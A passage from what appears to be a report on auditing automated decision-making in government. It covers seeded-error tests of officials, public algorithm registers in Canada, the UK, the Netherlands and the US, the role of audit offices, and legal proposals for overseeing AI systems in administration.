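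*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science, adds two useful precautions. The tester should establish the right answer independently before changing anything, and should introduce only one known error, so that it is clear what the reviewer missed. The protocol also compares a neutral request with an explicit request to audit the material, a comparison that could help explain why officials miss errors. Suppose they catch 30% of planted errors during ordinary work. If they catch 80% when asked to look for mistakes, they have the information and skill they need but are not using them, perhaps because they are too busy. If they still catch 30%, more time alone may not help.

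A drill during ordinary work shows how people usually behave, but the planted error might affect a real decision. Hunter and colleagues would not run drills in live work unless the investigator is confident of stopping them in time, and they suggest a separate training environment for the most dangerous settings. For benefits or asylum decisions, the safest approach is to use invented applicants or altered copies of closed files, and to block the system from sending letters or changing payments. The auditor should then check that the block worked.

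Seeded tests also deceive staff. The agency can make this fairer by telling staff that tests will happen, without saying when, and by explaining each test afterwards. Hunter and colleagues warn that drills may make people anxious or lead them to distrust good advice. Some staff might turn to AI tools that their employer does not monitor.

Small tests are unreliable for judging individual officials. If officials catch 10 of 40 planted errors, the office's catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%, and one official's record on two files is almost no evidence of that official's ability. The agency should first use the results to improve the process, especially if most people miss the same error. Testing 40 files at half an hour each also takes 20 hours of work away from real applicants.

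### Registers and impact assessments

An auditor inside government can demand logs and run tests, but a journalist or an applicant's lawyer often has to start with what the agency publishes. In a growing number of countries, that includes a register of the software the agency uses.

Canada has the most developed combination of rules and disclosure among the countries discussed here. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a human to make the final decision when a system is in either of the two highest impact levels. Since 2023, federal institutions have also had to publish an impact assessment and the findings of a peer review before launching a system covered by the directive. These documents should help an auditor identify the criteria and data while the agency can still change them.

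Published records are less complete than the rules suggest. *Bureaucratic Silences* cites a count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools had a public assessment, although some of the 303 may not have needed one. The study also examined all 409 entries in Canada's AI Register, which came from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. About 86% of the systems were for government staff, but the entries rarely explained how staff learn to interpret the output. A border agency tool that flags travellers and goods uses 28 banks of personal data, but its entry contains almost nothing about how officers review the flags.

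The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications, though it may list the tool under another description. A lawyer who searched for that name would find nothing, which is another reason to begin an audit with the decision instead of a list of software.

The UK's transparency records have been compulsory for central government since February 2024. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) explains that departments write their own records, nobody outside checks them, and there is no penalty for leaving a tool out. A department should update a record after a substantive change, including a change to the wider process around the tool. HMRC's removal of the payroll check seems to be such a change. But each organisation decides what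 is substantive, and there is no fixed deadline for updates. China gives companies ten working days to report changes to algorithms on its compulsory register, though it publishes much less of what they submit.

The Dutch register entry for Avola shows why an auditor should ask for the assessment itself. The entry recorded that the city had completed a data protection assessment and a fundamental rights assessment, but published neither. The fundamental rights assessment, later obtained for *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, gave no error rate. The city had answered the question about errors by saying they occurred but were too rare to put a figure on. The errors may well be rare, but the city could not show this without counting them.

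These gaps are common. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (Das and Guha, 2026) compared 8,368 records covering 72 countries. Only the United States inventory had a field for how to appeal. The Dutch and US registers had fields for risks, the French and Dutch for the legal basis, and the French and US for external evaluation. Agencies may also leave fields blank. In the US inventory, they had filled in an average of 55% of the fields.

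Registers do not list every government system. Das and Guha compared the UK's 133 records with 135 UK records in a European database and could confirm only six matches. For the Netherlands, they confirmed nine between the 1,507 records in the national register and the 168 in the European database. Different definitions and vague descriptions may have hidden some matches, so the true overlap could be larger.

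Registers are still worth having, because preparing an entry can push an agency to take stock of its systems and their risks, according to research cited in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. Governments could make registers more useful to auditors by adding the date of the last change, the override rate, the result of the last seeded test and the job title of the person who can pause the system. Even a blank test result would be informative, since an agency with no seeded test to report would have to leave that field empty.

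### What audit offices can add

Public audit offices have powers that outsiders lack, and some have begun to publish guidance. The 2021 AI accountability framework from GAO, the US congressional audit agency, covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and includes questions about human supervision. An auditor could answer those questions with a seeded test instead of a written procedure. Audit offices have also examined algorithm registers. Rotterdam's Court of Auditors concluded in 2024 that it was unclear whom the city's register was supposed to inform.

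Staffing may limit which checks audit offices can carry out. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) predicts that checks under the EU's AI Act will range from simple checklists to experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist takes little staff time and is easy to repeat, but an auditor could tick "staff can override the system" for both offices in the worked example. Experiments would distinguish the two, but they require expertise in user studies that many auditors don't have. A sensible compromise is to use the checklist everywhere and reserve experiments for decisions that can deprive someone of their home, income or liberty.

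### Software can make government easier to check

Software can obscure who is responsible for a decision, but in some ways it is easier to audit than a person. An auditor can run 10,000 invented applicants through a program overnight, changing only their surnames, whereas an official would soon notice the test. A fixed rule also gives the same answer on Friday afternoon as on Monday morning. Language models are harder to test because they may answer the same question differently each time, but the auditor can repeat the question and measure the variation.

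Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that governments need experts to deal with complicated technology, but that expert decisions are hard for courts, legislators and the public to understand. American law responded by requiring records and reasons, which are now so long that they have become part of the problem. One revision of an air-pollution limit took three years to change a single number, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page preamble. Caputo thinks AI could help overseers search such records, translate the technical parts and find the assumptions a decision depends on.

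He proposes three legal changes to go with this. Agencies would keep a file on each AI system's purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. They would have to follow a formal procedure before making an update that effectively changes the rule the system applies. Courts would give more weight to an agency's decision if the agency had audited its software to a set standard.

The rule on updates is the most promising. If it had covered rule-based software, it might have forced ICE to explain the version of its detention software that could no longer recommend release. Giving weight to audits is riskier because the result depends on what the audit standard tests. An audit of the software alone would report the same 92% accuracy for Office A and Office B and miss the difference between their officials. Overseers who rely on AI summaries of the record could also miss whatever the summaries leave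 out, as asylum caseworkers can.

The law does not always require consistency. In *Human Control and Discretion in AI-driven Decision-making in Government*, Mitrou, Janssen and Loukis (2021) accept that pre-programmed rules can make decisions predictable. But systems that keep learning from new data may change their answers over time, and rules learned from old decisions can repeat old prejudices. Mitrou and colleagues want more human control where important information is unstructured, where it is unclear which law applies, or where officials have to balance competing rights. In those cases, applying one rule to everyone may be unlawful, because the official was supposed to consider the person's circumstances.

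An audit can establish who has decision power, but not who ought to have it. Suppose it finds that the programmers determine practically every outcome and the officials almost none. For a pension that everyone receives at 67, that is probably what the legislature wanted, and an official who could make exceptions would be a worse safeguard than a well-tested program. For a decision to detain someone, the same finding could mean that the agency is breaking the law. Mitrou and colleagues describe a similar distinction in German law, under which an agency may fully automate a decision only if a law permits it and the decision leaves no room for discretion.
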